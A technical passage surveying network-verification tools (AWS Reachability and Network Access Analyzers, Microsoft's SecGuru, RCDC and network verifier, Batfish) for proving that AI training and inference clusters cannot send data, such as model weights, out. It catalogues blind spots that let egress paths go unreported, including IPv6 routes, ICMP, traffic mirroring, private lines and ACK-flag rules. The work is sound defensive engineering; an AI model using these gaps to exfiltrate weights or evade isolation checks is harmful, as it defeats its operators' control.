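Deleting the ACL from the example cluster's model showed whether a second barrier stood behind it. Reachability Analyzer automates something similar.

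When the product finds no open path, it looks for a blocked path, which is a complete route from the source to the destination that the current settings block. It also identifies the settings that would have to change to open that route. Bayless and colleagues designed the analysis for people trying to repair a connection, but an isolation team can use it to see which settings block traffic between the cluster and the internet.

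The method treats the formula as a set of conditions, F, and looks for a minimal correction subset, C, with two properties:

```
F without C is satisfiable
F without C, plus any one condition from C, is unsatisfiable
```

So dropping all the conditions in C opens a path, and putting any one of them back closes it.

Tiros sorts conditions into three groups, because those that no customer can change are useless as advice. The first group contains the customer's own settings, such as routes and firewall rules. The second contains fixed rules of AWS networking, such as the rule that a customer normally can't redirect packets bound for a local address inside the VPC. The third contains conditions that must stay in force, including the query itself.

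Tiros first checks whether the query is compatible with AWS's fixed rules. If it is, Tiros looks for a correction subset only among the customer's settings, so an administrator could change everything on the resulting list. If a fixed rule blocks the path, Tiros returns only the part of the path up to that point.

In the example cluster after the clock fix, only the ACL blocks the traffic, so the path would have one blocking reason. Once the operator also deletes the default route, there should be two. The operator could record the number of blocking reasons after every network change. A drop from two to one would show that someone had removed a safeguard, even though the cluster stayed unreachable.

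A minimal list of blocking reasons isn't necessarily the shortest one, so the number has to be read with care. Bayless and colleagues give the example of an instance that has no public address and whose security group, a firewall attached to its network interface, rejects packets to the internet. A direct path to the internet needs two changes, a firewall rule and a public address, while a path through an existing NAT gateway needs only a route to that gateway. They say Tiros might show the direct path first. In a later section, they say the result always has the fewest possible blocking reasons, which doesn't fit this example.

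An isolation team should therefore read a count of two as "at most two". A count of one is exact, because a count of zero would mean the path was already open. To look for a path out with a lower count, the team can require the path to pass through a NAT gateway and rerun the analysis.

Even an exact count is a poor measure of how hard the changes would be to make. One administrator may control both settings, and one faulty script could change both at once.

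In the test on 1,000 unreachable queries, the analysis produced a complete blocked path for 63.2%, a partial path for 7.4% and nothing for 29.4%. Of the complete paths, 60% had one blocking reason and 97% had three or fewer. The extra analysis took 0.3 seconds on average. The queries came from customers of a troubleshooting product, and many probably concerned connections meant to work, so the results don't indicate how many barriers a deliberately isolated network has.

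In 80% of the cases where the analysis returned nothing, the source and destination were in VPCs with no connection between them. This is encouraging for isolation, but the method only relaxes conditions on the existing network, so it doesn't count the steps needed to attach a new gateway. The other 20%, about 59 of the original 1,000 queries, involved resources that the user couldn't access or Tiros didn't support. For those queries, an "unreachable" result wasn't evidence that anything blocked the traffic.

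### VPC Reachability Analyzer

Each analysis takes one source and one destination. For an isolation check, the source might be a GPU machine's network interface and the destination an internet gateway, the component that connects a VPC to the public internet. The user can also specify a protocol, addresses and ports. The source and destination must be in the same Region (AWS's term for a group of data centres in one area). They must also be in the same VPC or in VPCs joined by a supported connection, but they can belong to different accounts within one organisation.

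If the destination is an address outside AWS, the product follows the path only as far as the relevant gateway (AWS, 2023). That is enough for an isolation check, since data that reaches the internet gateway has already left the cluster.

Testing every machine against every exit in a cluster with 1,000 machines and five possible exits takes 5,000 analyses. AWS's user guide, *Reachability Analyzer*, lists default quotas of 10,000 stored analyses and 100 running at a time. An analysis fails if the network changes while it is running. This protects against mixing settings from different moments, but it is inconvenient in a cluster that adds and removes machines all day.

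If several paths are open, Reachability Analyzer displays only the shortest, so a cluster's permitted exit path used to be able to hide a forbidden one. AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion* (2025) announced an option that helps. If an inference cluster may send data out only through a particular firewall, the operator can exclude that firewall and run the query again. Any path the tool then finds bypasses the firewall. Bayless and colleagues explain that Tiros excludes a component by removing it from the graph, so the second search is as exhaustive as the first.

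A negative answer comes with one or more explanation codes, and these differ greatly in value to an auditor:

| Explanation code | What it means | Value as evidence of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| NO_ROUTE_TO_DESTINATION | The routing table has no applicable route | Good, for this source and destination |
| SUBNET_ACL_RESTRICTION | The subnet's ACL has to admit the traffic | Good, but there may be no second barrier |
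| DISCONNECTED_VPCS | No supported resource connects the two VPCs | Good only if no unsupported resource connects them |
| NO_PATH | The search failed for one of several reasons, which include an unsupported feature such as IPv6 | Unclear until someone finds the reason |
| TGW_RTB_ROUTES_ARE_UNKNOWN | The product doesn't know the routes in a transit gateway, which joins several VPCs | None |
| UNKNOWN_PEERED_SGS | The product can't see a VPC on the other side of a connection, and treats rules that refer to its security groups as denying traffic | None |

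The last code in the table appears when the product treats an unknown rule as a block. This default does little harm to someone repairing a connection, because the code points to the problem, but an auditor who reads only "not reachable" could mistake missing information for isolation.

Reachability Analyzer can wrongly report traffic as allowed or blocked because it doesn't support every AWS Network Firewall rule. It supports rules that match on protocol, addresses and ports, but not lists of domain names or rules written for Suricata, a program that inspects the contents of traffic. According to AWS's *Reachability Analyzer additional detail codes*, the analyzer ignores an unsupported rule even if that rule has higher priority than the one it applies, and attaches a warning.

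If a firewall's first rule permits traffic to a software supplier's domain and its second rule denies everything, a product that ignores the first rule and applies the second will report that traffic is blocked when some can leave. If the ignored rule denies traffic and the next one permits it, the product will raise a false alarm. The first error is a real concern because allowlists of domain names are a natural way to run the weakest grade of isolation.

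The product also checks the return path for many TCP connections, but it checks only the outward path when the traffic crosses a transit gateway's routing table. Checking both directions makes sense for troubleshooting, because TCP can't set up a connection unless replies get back. When the goal is isolation, the return check could hide a path on which packets can leave but replies can't return. One-way packets are enough to carry stolen data, so the operator should repeat the query with UDP.

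### Network Access Analyzer

Network Access Analyzer is closer in form to the property that an isolation team wants to prove. The user writes a Network Access Scope, which AWS's *What is Network Access Analyzer?* describes as a list of paths to match and a list of exceptions. For the example cluster, a scope might amount to this:

```
MATCH    source:       any network interface in the cluster's VPC
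         destination:  any internet gateway, peering connection, VPC endpoint,
                       virtual private gateway or transit gateway attachment

EXCLUDE  destination:  the endpoint of the approved storage service
```

A peering connection joins two VPCs, a VPC endpoint gives private access to a service, and a virtual private gateway connects a VPC to a network outside AWS. AWS supplies a ready-made scope, AWS-VPC-Egress, that covers outbound paths from VPCs to all these kinds of exit. Every path that matches a scope and isn't an exception becomes a finding. If the exceptions are the permitted exits, an empty list of findings looks like the desired proof.

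The search, however, comes with a weaker guarantee. AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), a draft for its European Sovereign Cloud, says that the product makes a "best effort" to return a diverse and representative set of findings. Running the same scope twice on the same network may produce different findings. The documentation doesn't guarantee that the list will contain at least one path whenever one exists, and an auditor would need that guarantee to treat an empty list as proof that there are no paths.

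AWS's *Quotas and considerations for Network Access Analyzer* lists limits on each analysis, although the launch announcement said customers could analyse networks of any size and complexity. An analysis includes every network interface in the account and Region, stops after four hours, and returns at most 10,000 findings, a limit customers can't raise. If the scope is too broad, harmless paths could fill the findings and a dangerous one could be left out.

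The two products work best together. An operator can use Network Access Analyzer to search widely for exits, including forgotten ones, and then run Reachability Analyzer on each source and exit to get exhaustive answers. *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer and Amazon VPC Network Access Analyzer* (2025) announced in October 2025 that both products were available to US government users in AWS's GovCloud Regions. Its example for Network Access Analyzer is a search for paths that bypass a firewall between web applications and the internet.

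### Missed exits and false alarms

A gap in a tool's model can cause a false alarm, where the tool reports a path that the real network would block, which wastes some of an engineer's time. It can also cause a missed exit, where the tool doesn't report an open path and engineers may wrongly conclude that the cluster is isolated. Most of the documented gaps in Network Access Analyzer cause missed exits.

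| What Network Access Analyzer leaves out | Error | How an operator can compensate |
|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Missed exit | Confirm that the cluster's VPC has no IPv6 addresses |
| Protocols other than TCP and UDP | Missed exit | Search the ACLs and security groups for rules that permit them |
| Resources in other accounts and Regions | Missed exit | Count every connection to them as an exit |
| Direct Connect, AWS's private line to a customer's premises | Missed exit | List the lines and what they attach to |
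| Traffic mirroring | Missed exit | List the mirroring sessions |
| Customer instances that forward packets | Missed exit | Query the paths into and out of each such instance |
| Rules in AWS Network Firewall | False alarm | Check the path in Reachability Analyzer |
| Very long paths | Missed exit | Look for chains of NAT gateways or load balancers |
| Whether replies can return | False alarm if the traffic needs a reply | Treat the path as real, since data can leave without one |

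IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, uses 128-bit addresses. A subnet can use both IPv4 and IPv6, each with its own routes. If an operator deletes the IPv4 default route but forgets the IPv6 one, a query about IPv4 will find no open path even though the IPv6 route is still open. Reachability Analyzer also has this limitation, because it analyses only the IPv4 addresses of a machine that has both kinds.

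The restriction to TCP and UDP leaves out ICMP, the protocol that the "ping" command uses to test whether a machine responds. A ping packet can carry arbitrary data, so a program could use pings to send a file out in small pieces. Even a perfect search of TCP and UDP paths wouldn't find a rule that permits only ICMP.

A large AI company may keep its research cluster in one account and its shared services in another, in which case Network Access Analyzer is likely to miss some paths between them. The tool doesn't follow a path into the second account, and it omits paths through subnets that another account shares with the first. A scope that ends at the peering connection should still find the way out of the cluster, but the operator has to count that connection as an exit or examine the other account too. Reachability Analyzer has handled several accounts in one organisation since November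 2022, but only within one Region.

Direct Connect can provide a fast private link that someone would want for moving model weights. The path may never touch the public internet, so a search for internet gateways would miss it. Listing the account's Direct Connect connections is more reliable here than running a reachability query.

Traffic mirroring copies the packets that pass through a network interface and sends the copies to another destination, usually for security monitoring. The analyzers' findings cover the routes of the original packets but not those of the copies. An administrator could mirror a storage server's traffic to a machine with internet access without adding a route for the GPU machines, and neither analyzer would report the connection.

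Companies sometimes run their own firewall or address translator on an ordinary virtual machine, which then forwards packets for other machines. Network Access Analyzer can't trace a path through such a machine, because the AWS settings don't describe what its software does with packets. If a GPU machine can reach the instance and the instance can reach the internet, the operator has to work out whether the GPU machine can reach the internet through it. As with relays, this requires knowing what software the instance runs.

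Both products have a related problem with Gateway Load Balancers, which send traffic to inspection machines. Network Access Analyzer assumes that the inspection machines return each packet unchanged. Reachability Analyzer leaves the load balancer and those machines out of the path and attaches a warning. If the inspection software would have blocked the packet, the reported path is a false alarm. If an inspection machine has its own connection to the internet, the tool can miss that route out.

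The limit on path length affects only unusual networks, such as those in which one NAT gateway sends packets directly to another. Such a chain rarely arises by accident, but an insider who knew about the limit could build one on purpose. AWS lists no such limit for Reachability Analyzer, although Bayless and colleagues don't explain how Tiros decides how many copies of its graph a query needs.

New features can open gaps that older documentation doesn't list. InfoQ's *AWS PrivateLink Tunnel Endpoints Open a Whole CIDR Range to Another Account* (2026) describes a type of VPC endpoint that gives a VPC access to an entire network segment in another account, instead of one resource at a time. The sender wraps each packet inside another packet, using the GENEVE format. The endpoint passes only TCP and DNS (internet name lookups), and access logs can't identify which workload behind the endpoint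 sent the traffic.

A cluster with such an endpoint could connect to many machines outside it. AWS's published lists of supported components for the two analyzers don't mention tunnel endpoints. An ordinary query is also less informative when packets are wrapped, because the outer header gives the endpoint's address and the final destination is in the inner packet. Unless AWS confirms that the analyzers follow these tunnels, an operator should list the VPC's endpoints directly and count every tunnel endpoint as an egress path.

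## SecGuru and Azure's network checks

Tiros looks for a path through a whole network, whereas Microsoft started by checking single ACLs. Its tool SecGuru has done this in Azure since 2013, and *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) calls it arguably a pioneering industrial use of network verification. Microsoft later applied the same method to forwarding tables. Azure's customers get a different tool that covers only their own virtual networks, so a company that rents its AI cluster can't check the underlying network.

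### One ACL as a formula

SecGuru treats each header field as a bit-vector, a string of bits of fixed length that a solver can also compare as a number. The range 10.30.0.0/24 becomes the condition that the destination lies between 10.30.0.0 and 10.30.0.255. The ACL as a whole becomes a predicate, a formula that is true for exactly the packets that the list permits. After the clock fix, the example cluster's ACL looks like this:

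```
ACL =
  if   protocol = 6   and 10.30.0.0 ≤ destination ≤ 10.30.0.255 and port = 2049  then true
  else if protocol = 6   and 10.40.0.0 ≤ destination ≤ 10.40.0.255 and port = 443   then true
  else if protocol = 17  and destination = 10.30.0.5            and port = 123   then true
  else false
```

Each rule appears only once, so the formula grows in step with the list, and some of Azure's lists have thousands of rules.

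Not every device reads a list from the top. Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, in *Automated Analysis and Debugging of Network Connectivity Policies*, explain that Azure's routers apply the first rule that matches, but that the packet filters in its hypervisors let any matching deny rule override every permit rule. (A hypervisor is the software that runs several customers' virtual machines on one server.) The hypervisor's formula is:

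```
(some permit rule matches)  AND NOT  (some deny rule matches)
```

The example ACL ends with a rule that denies everything, which would block all the cluster's traffic under the hypervisor's convention. A tool that mistakenly applied this convention to a router's list would report the subnet as sealed even if the permit rules let traffic out.

SecGuru can compare an ACL with a contract, a statement of which traffic the list must permit or must block. One of Azure's contracts, according to Bjørner and Jayaraman, in *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure*, is that tenants' machines can't reach the SSH ports of management devices. (A tenant is a customer whose machines run in the cloud.) For the example cluster, a useful contract is that every permitted packet goes to storage or to the mirror:

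```
ACL  IMPLIES  (destination in 10.30.0.0/24  OR  destination in 10.40.0.0/24)
```

Z3 tests the implication by looking for a packet that the ACL permits but whose destination is in neither range. With the original clock rule, a UDP packet to port 123 at 203.0.113.9 is such a packet. After the fix there are none, so the contract holds.

This check ignores routes. A broken contract therefore doesn't prove a leak, because a missing route may still stop the packet. But if the contract holds, the ACL will keep blocking that traffic even if somebody later adds a default route, as long as the traffic still has to pass through the ACL.

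### Listing every difference

SecGuru can also compare two versions of an ACL. The formula uses an exclusive or, written ⊕, which is true when exactly one of its two sides is true:

```
old ⊕ new   =   (old AND NOT new)  OR  (new AND NOT old)
```

If no packet satisfies it, the two lists behave identically, however different they look. Suppose the engineer who fixed the clock rule also tidied the list by merging the storage and mirror rules:

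| Rule | Action | Protocol | Destination | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permit | TCP | 10.30.0.0/24 or 10.40.0.0/24 | 443 or 2049 |
| 2 | Permit | UDP | 10.30.0.5 | 123 |
| 3 | Deny | Any | Anywhere | Any |

A comparison with the original ACL would give these differences:

| Permitted by | Protocol | Destination | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old list only | UDP | 0.0.0.0 to 10.30.0.4, and 10.30.0.6 to 255.255.255.255 | 123 |
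| New list only | TCP | 10.30.0.0/24 | 443 |
| New list only | TCP | 10.40.0.0/24 | 2049 |

The first row is the fix the engineer intended. The merge added the other two by accident, because a rule with two ranges and two ports permits all four combinations. GPU machines can now reach any file-sharing service running on the mirror, and the mirror has access to the internet.

A solver returns one packet at a time, and the first row of the table covers about 2⁶⁴ packets from the GPU subnet, so Jayaraman and colleagues' algorithm groups packets into blocks. It starts from a single packet, say one to 203.0.113.9, and widens each field as far as possible. For the destination, it uses Z3 to find the nearest lower address that isn't part of the difference, here 10.30.0.5, and then searches upwards in the same way. It records the resulting block, excludes it and uses Z3 to find another packet, this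 time with a destination below 10.30.0.5. A simpler version of the algorithm would start a second block here, but the full version adds the new range to the first block, so both ranges fit in one row.

Grouping packets into blocks can greatly shorten the description of a difference. In his talk *Network Verification*, Bjørner (2016) gave the example of a difference with two source ranges, two destination ranges and two ports. It contains 2²⁷ packets (about 134 million), which fit into eight blocks if each field can hold only one range, or into one block if a field can hold several.

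For isolation, the "new list only" rows matter most. If those rows are empty, the new list permits nothing that the old one didn't, so a reviewer who approved the old list doesn't need to read all of the new one.

The comparison can include TCP flags, the bits in a packet that mark its role in a connection. Many router ACLs keep no record of open connections, so engineers let replies through with a rule that permits any TCP packet with the ACK or RST flag. Jayaraman and colleagues compared two lists that differed only by such a rule. SecGuru reported six combinations of flags, which together cover every valid TCP packet except the SYN packets that open a connection. On a cluster's outbound ACL, the same rule would create an egress path to any address. A program with administrator rights can set the ACK flag on any packet it sends, and the router has no record of connections to check the packet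 against.

On Azure's real ACLs, which had 200 to 1,000 rules, checking a contract took 0.3 seconds and listing all the differences took 3 seconds. The slowest test, which compared two unrelated artificial lists of 15,000 rules each, took 59 minutes. That delay is unlikely to matter much in practice, because operators compare versions of the same list.

### Results in production

By 2015, SecGuru was checking Azure's ACLs once a day and after every router update. Bjørner and Jayaraman report more than 40,000 checks a month, each taking 150 to 600 milliseconds. At 600 milliseconds each, 40,000 checks take less than seven hours of computing.

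While Azure was building out its data centres, SecGuru raised about one alert a day. Each alert identified three to five wrong /20 address ranges, roughly 16,000 addresses in total. Jayaraman and colleagues say that deviations commonly came from administrators who had changed settings to debug a live problem. The forgotten default route in the example cluster is the same sort of mistake, and administrators running a training cluster under deadline pressure will probably make similar ones.

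SecGuru also helped Microsoft clean up an old ACL at the edge of its network. The ACL had grown to about 3,000 rules over several years. The engineers wrote contracts for the connections they understood and classed everything else as "don't care". They ran the contracts before each change and added new ones afterwards. The list shrank to about 1,000 rules without an outage.

That is good evidence that the engineers didn't block traffic somebody needed. It is weaker evidence about traffic nobody needed, because no customer complains about an extra open port. A leak could easily be among the "don't cares", so an isolation team's contracts must instead require the ACL to block everything except the permitted exits.

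Part of the method is publicly available. Microsoft's *Open Source Tools for System Correctness* lists Firewall Checker, a library that uses Z3 to compare two firewalls. Microsoft built it to analyse changes to the Windows firewalls on Azure's machines. *Checking Firewall Equivalence with Z3* describes this use. An auditor could use Firewall Checker to compare firewall rules without relying on the operator's software.

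### Checking each router separately

By 2015 SecGuru was also retrieving and checking about 500 gigabytes of routing tables a day. An Azure data centre had between a dozen and a few hundred routers, each with a few thousand rules. The tables came from the routers, so they included routes learned from neighbours by BGP. An auditor reading such tables would see any default route missing from the cluster's own settings.

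Checking all these tables as one formula would require a snapshot of every router at the same moment, which is hard to take in a large data centre because, as *Libra* points out, the forwarding state is constantly changing. Microsoft relied on the layout of its data centres instead. A switch at the top of each rack (a host leaf) connects to cluster spines, which connect to data centre spines and then to border leaves. "Cluster" here means a group of racks. Bjørner and Jayaraman give simplified versions of three contracts:

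- A host leaf sends traffic for another cluster to a router in the layer above.
- It delivers traffic for its own cluster locally, or sends it to a router in the layer above that belongs to the same cluster.
- Two routers in the same layer of a cluster treat that cluster's addresses identically.

The last contract catches cases where only one router in a redundant group has the right settings. This fault can otherwise go unnoticed because traffic may flow normally until that router fails.

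Microsoft's next tool, RCDC (Reality Checker for Data Centers), does this at a larger scale. Padhye and colleagues explain that RCDC checks local contracts in parallel, without maintaining a global snapshot, and that the contracts are derived automatically from the network's architecture. According to Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Switch as a Verifier*, RCDC verifies that all the shortest paths through the data centre are available.

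It may seem odd that checks on single routers can establish anything about whole paths. The argument is an induction on distance. Pick a destination rack and label every router with its distance from that rack, in hops. Each router's contract is to send packets for the rack to all its neighbours that are one hop closer, and to no others. Then, on every hop:

```
distance after the hop  =  distance before the hop − 1
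```

Each router uses every neighbour that is closer to the destination, so all the shortest paths are available. A packet that starts four hops away arrives after four hops, and it can't loop because each hop brings it closer. To check a router, the tool needs only that router's table and the datacentre's planned network layout. Xiang and colleagues note that RCDC's designers compared such local contracts to the way programmers prove a loop correct, by finding a statement that stays true each time round.

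The argument depends on a regular design, in which every router has a known place in the hierarchy, every address range belongs to a known rack, and the cables match the plan. Bjørner and Jayaraman warn that their contracts don't carry over to arbitrary networks.

### Local checks for isolation

RCDC's contracts are about availability, which is nearly the opposite of isolation. They make sure packets for known addresses arrive, while an isolation team wants packets for outside addresses to be dropped.

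The same kind of argument works for isolation, and it doesn't need a regular layout. If every device inside the boundary either drops a packet or forwards it to another device inside, a packet that starts inside can't leave, however many hops it takes. Only a device with a link across the boundary can break this rule, so only those devices need checking. If the cluster has permitted exits, the contract for each border device lets only the listed packets through.

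The check also covers packets that a relay creates, because the contract applies to every packet at the border, whichever machine made it. The mirror in the example cluster gets around the check only because its own connections to the internet are on the permitted list.

The disadvantage of checking each device against its own contract is false alarms. Suppose a firewall inside the cluster drops everything on its way to a gateway, and the gateway would forward anything it received. No packet gets out, but the gateway still breaks its contract. Xiang and colleagues' research prototype, Coral, handles cases like this by having each device use its neighbours' counts to work out how many copies of a packet would reach the destination from its own position. For isolation, the count has to be zero at every GPU machine. The gateway's count would be one, but the firewall drops the packet, so the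 count would be zero at the firewall and at every machine behind it.

A regular design, which most large data centres have, still helps because a program can then write the contracts. In *Scaling Network Verification using Symmetry and Surgery*, Plotkin, Bjørner and colleagues (2016) describe networks with about 100,000 machines that are highly regular by design. These are often fat trees, in which layers of switches connect through many parallel links. *Running BGP in Data Centers at Scale*, from Facebook, describes giving neighbouring devices at the same level the same configuration.

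The compute fabrics that join accelerators in different racks are usually fat trees too, so they probably suit this kind of checking well. But they are also the least likely place for a leak, because the outside connections in NVIDIA's reference design are on the in-band and out-of-band management networks. Those connections vary from site to site, so a person will have to write at least some of the contracts for them.

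### Growth since 2019

In *The only constant in life is change*, a 2022 talk to network operators, Tantsura reported that Azure's forwarding-table verifier was continuously checking more than 100,000 devices in a network that went through thousands of changes a day. The verifier tested the local correctness of each device as well as global reachability, and errors triggered automated or manual repair.

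Microsoft had also begun to test changes before making them. A simulator computed the forwarding tables that a new configuration would produce, for up to 10,000 routers within minutes. A testing framework called Spock then checked those tables. Engineers write the requirements as ordinary software tests, except that one line can cover all packets instead of one sample. A failed test returns a packet and the path it took.

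For an isolated cluster, checking a change before it is made is more useful than checking afterwards, when a file may already have left. The accuracy of an advance check depends on how well the simulator predicts the real routers' behaviour, and Microsoft compared the simulated and real behaviour every day. As of 2025, Microsoft said it was still developing and deploying network verification tools.

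### The tool for customers

Customers can't use any of these tools to check Azure's routers. They can use the network verifier in Azure Virtual Network Manager, a service for administering virtual networks. Microsoft lists the verifier as generally available in 11 regions.

A customer describes the traffic in an Azure reachability analysis intent. The source can be a virtual machine, a subnet or the internet. The destination can be any of these, or a storage account or a database. The customer also specifies a protocol, ports and addresses. The addresses can be IPv4 or IPv6, an advantage over AWS's analyzers, which handle only IPv4.

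To check the example cluster, an operator would choose the GPU subnet as the source and the public internet as the destination. According to Microsoft's *Verify resource reachability with network verifier*, a run may take a couple of minutes. The result is a file in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. It first shows whether all, some or none of the packets reached the destination, then gives the path and any point where something blocked it.

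If a cluster has a permitted exit, "some" is the expected answer, and it doesn't show whether there is a second exit. The form has no field for exceptions, so to leave out the address 203.0.113.9, the operator has to cover the rest of the IPv4 addresses with 32 separate ranges, one for each bit of that address. A script could generate the ranges, and Azure can run several analyses in parallel.

The verifier accounts for route tables, links between virtual networks, private endpoints and several kinds of security rule. Microsoft warns that traffic may not match the result if it depends on a service the verifier doesn't support.

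| Stated limit | Effect on an isolation check |
|---|---|
| It covers only static Azure Firewall rules about addresses and ports | The result can be wrong where a rule permits or blocks traffic by domain name |
| Services that aren't listed may change the outcome | NAT Gateway and ExpressRoute, Azure's private line to a customer's premises, are not on the list, so the operator has to look for them separately |
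| A subnet must contain at least one running virtual machine | An empty subnet gives no result, which is not the same as a clean one |
| Each analysis covers one intent | A full check needs many runs |

The second limit is the most serious, because NAT gateways and private lines are ordinary ways out of a network. Until recently, machines in some Azure networks could also reach the internet by default, an even less visible exit. According to *Networking Foundation* (Helm, 2026), Microsoft is phasing out this default access, and new virtual networks have been disconnected from the internet by default since March 2026. Older networks may still have this access, so their operators have reason to check.

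The customer can give another user, such as an outside auditor, access to a single verifier workspace. That user can write and run queries there but can't open the rest of the network manager. An auditor with this access doesn't have to rely on a report that the operator prepared. However, the analysis covers only the resources within the network manager's scope, which the operator sets.

### What a tenant can't check

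A cluster in a public cloud uses two networks. The tenant configures a virtual network, and the provider's underlying network of routers, switches and hypervisors carries the virtual network's packets.

| | Provider's checks | Tenant's check |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | SecGuru, RCDC and later forwarding-table checks | Network verifier |
| What they read | ACLs and forwarding tables of Azure's own devices | Settings of the customer's virtual network |
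| What counts as an error | A breach of Microsoft's contracts | Any path that the customer doesn't want |
| Who gets the results | Azure's engineers | The customer, and anyone the customer lets in |

Either side's check can pass while there is a leak on the other side. If a faulty hypervisor filter lets a GPU machine reach one of Azure's management devices, the network verifier will still find no path, because the tenant's settings haven't changed. If the tenant attaches a gateway by mistake, SecGuru would not raise an alert, because Azure's customers are allowed to connect to the internet and most of them want to.

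The tenant's result therefore depends on the assumption that Azure's devices keep the virtual network separate from everything else. Microsoft's published work makes that more plausible, because it shows that Microsoft checks its devices all the time and has found real errors. But those errors also show that the devices' settings do go wrong, with about one alert a day in the period that Bjørner and Jayaraman describe. A tenant can't look up whether any of the alerts concerned the racks that hold its machines, because the network verifier doesn't return the results of Microsoft's internal checks.

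An AI company that owns its data centre controls both networks, so it can give an auditor the settings of both. For a rented cluster, the auditor needs the provider's cooperation as well as the tenant's. The auditor would need to see the contracts for the devices that carry the cluster's traffic and the results of checking them, which only the provider can supply. Bjørner and Jayaraman list making the service auditable among SecGuru's advantages, so the idea is familiar to Microsoft.

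## Batfish and networks whose routes are computed by protocols

In a VPC, the customer writes the routes and the provider stores them all in one format. An operator that builds its own cluster has no such list to check, because its switches compute their forwarding tables by exchanging messages. The switches follow instructions in configuration files, and each manufacturer has its own language for those files. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes one data centre with 1,283 devices, equipment from three manufacturers and seven million lines of configuration. It also describes an engineer who expected to change two devices to alter a network's connection to its internet provider. Tests with Batfish showed that ten devices needed changes, because their routing policies affected one another.

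Batfish is an open-source tool that predicts a network's forwarding tables from its configuration files and then checks where packets can go. It can check a change before anyone loads it onto the switches, and it can simulate a broken link. An auditor could instead read the tables from the live switches, as Microsoft does with Azure's routers. Those tables would include the effects of any software bugs, but they would cover only the configuration and conditions at that moment.

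### From files to forwarding tables

Batfish first translates every configuration file into a common format. If a Cisco file and an Arista file each set the cost of a link to 500, the translated records look the same. Routers within a network use these costs in OSPF, a protocol for finding the lowest-cost path to each destination. Many data centres also run BGP.

The user then supplies which links are working and which routes the outside neighbours announce. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, by Fogel, Fung and colleagues, calls this the environment. Batfish simulates the protocols in rounds. In each round, routers collect new routes from their neighbours, apply their own filters and keep the best route to each destination. The simulation stops when it reaches a fixed point, meaning that a round changes nothing.

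Suppose the example cluster's border router receives a default route from the owner's network. After one round, only the border router has the route. After two, the switches next to that router have it too, and a few rounds later it has spread to every switch that doesn't filter it out.

Some networks don't always settle on the same routes. For example, two border routers may receive the same route from outside, each set to prefer the other's path over its own. If both switch to the other's path at the same time, each withdraws its own announcement, so both lose the path they just chose. They switch back, and the cycle repeats. Real routers rarely stay in step, so the network settles into a state that depends on which router received the route first. Batfish avoids the cycle by never letting two neighbours exchange routes at the same time, and it reports networks that still don't settle.

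This makes the result repeatable, but the real network may settle into another state. Lopes and Rybalchenko, in *Fast BGP Simulation of Large Datacenters*, found a production network that could settle into several stable states, some of which had less protection against failures. A leak might likewise exist in one stable state but not in the one that Batfish simulates.

### Sets of packets as decision diagrams

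Once Batfish has the forwarding tables, it works out which packets can reach each point in the network. It stores each set of packets as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a series of yes-or-no tests on the bits of the header. A full decision tree would test every bit in turn and end in "true" for packets in the set and "false" for all others. For a 104-bit header, that tree would have 2¹⁰⁴ ends. A BDD shrinks it by merging identical branches and leaving out any test whose result makes no difference.

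The range 10.20.0.0/16 fixes the first 16 bits of an address, so its diagram tests those 16 bits, and a mismatch on any of them leads to "false". The diagram for all addresses outside that range tests the same bits with "true" and "false" swapped, whereas header space analysis needed 16 separate strings to describe them. For a given order of the bits, each set has exactly one diagram. The diagram for the empty set is just "false", so Batfish can detect immediately when no packet gets out.

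The order in which the diagrams test header fields strongly affects their size. Batfish tests the destination address first and then the source address, because networks filter and rewrite those fields most often. It uses 261 yes-or-no variables for any network, and the 11 real networks that Brown and colleagues measured needed at most six more. The variables cover ICMP, which AWS's Network Access Analyzer leaves out. But they describe only IPv4 headers, so the operator has to check separately for a forgotten IPv6 route.

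Three routers, as in an example from Brown and colleagues, are enough to show how sets of packets move through a network. The GPU machines are attached to R1, and R3 has a link to the outside. R1 splits its traffic to the outside between a direct link to R3 and a route through R2. An ACL on the direct link permits only SSH. The query is which TCP packets can get from the GPU machines to the outside.

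Each point in the network starts with an empty set of packets, except R1, which starts with all TCP packets. In every round, each point passes to the next points the packets in its set that the route or ACL between them allows. The receiving points add these packets to their own sets.

| Round | R1 | ACL on the direct link | R2 | R3 | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All TCP | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
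| 1 | All TCP | TCP to outside addresses | TCP to outside addresses | Empty | Empty |
| 2 | All TCP | TCP to outside addresses | TCP to outside addresses | TCP to outside addresses | Empty |
| 3 | All TCP | TCP to outside addresses | TCP to outside addresses | TCP to outside addresses | TCP to outside addresses |

In round 2, R3 receives only SSH packets over the direct link but receives every outside-bound TCP packet from R2. A fourth round changes nothing, so the calculation ends. The ACL has no effect on which packets can reach R3, because the packets it blocks can go through R2.

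A live test could easily miss this leak. Routers that divide traffic between paths usually keep each connection on one path, which they choose from its addresses, ports and protocol. If a tester's web connection takes the direct link, it fails, and the network looks closed. A second attempt from another source port might go through R2 and succeed. Batfish's standard multipath consistency query searches for packets that get through on some paths but not on others.

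Fogel and colleagues describe a case, based on a real university network, in which an attempt at isolation caused such an inconsistency. To keep outsiders away from a private address range, the operator configured one router to discard all packets bound for that range. That router then advertised its discard route to a neighbour, which began sending it some of the legitimate traffic. Batfish returned a sample packet, traced it along both paths and listed the route it matched at each router. Newer versions also show a similar packet that behaves correctly, for comparison.

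### Address translation, firewalls and required devices

For a NAT gateway, Batfish builds a diagram with two copies of the addresses and ports, one for the packet before translation and one for the packet after. It combines this diagram with the set of arriving packets, erases the "before" copy and passes on what remains. For example, a set of packets from 10.20.0.0/16 goes in, and a set from 198.51.100.4 comes out. Each point in the network stores only ordinary sets, so extra gateways on a path add no variables, and Batfish needs no limit on the number of rewrites. An auditor has to ask about that limit when a tool copies the header for each rewrite.

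Many firewalls are stateful, meaning they remember open connections and let the replies through. Batfish handles them in two passes. The forward pass finds every connection the firewall could record, and the return pass lets through the packets that match one. For an isolated cluster, the forward pass should start outside it, so the return pass shows what a GPU machine could send out in its replies.

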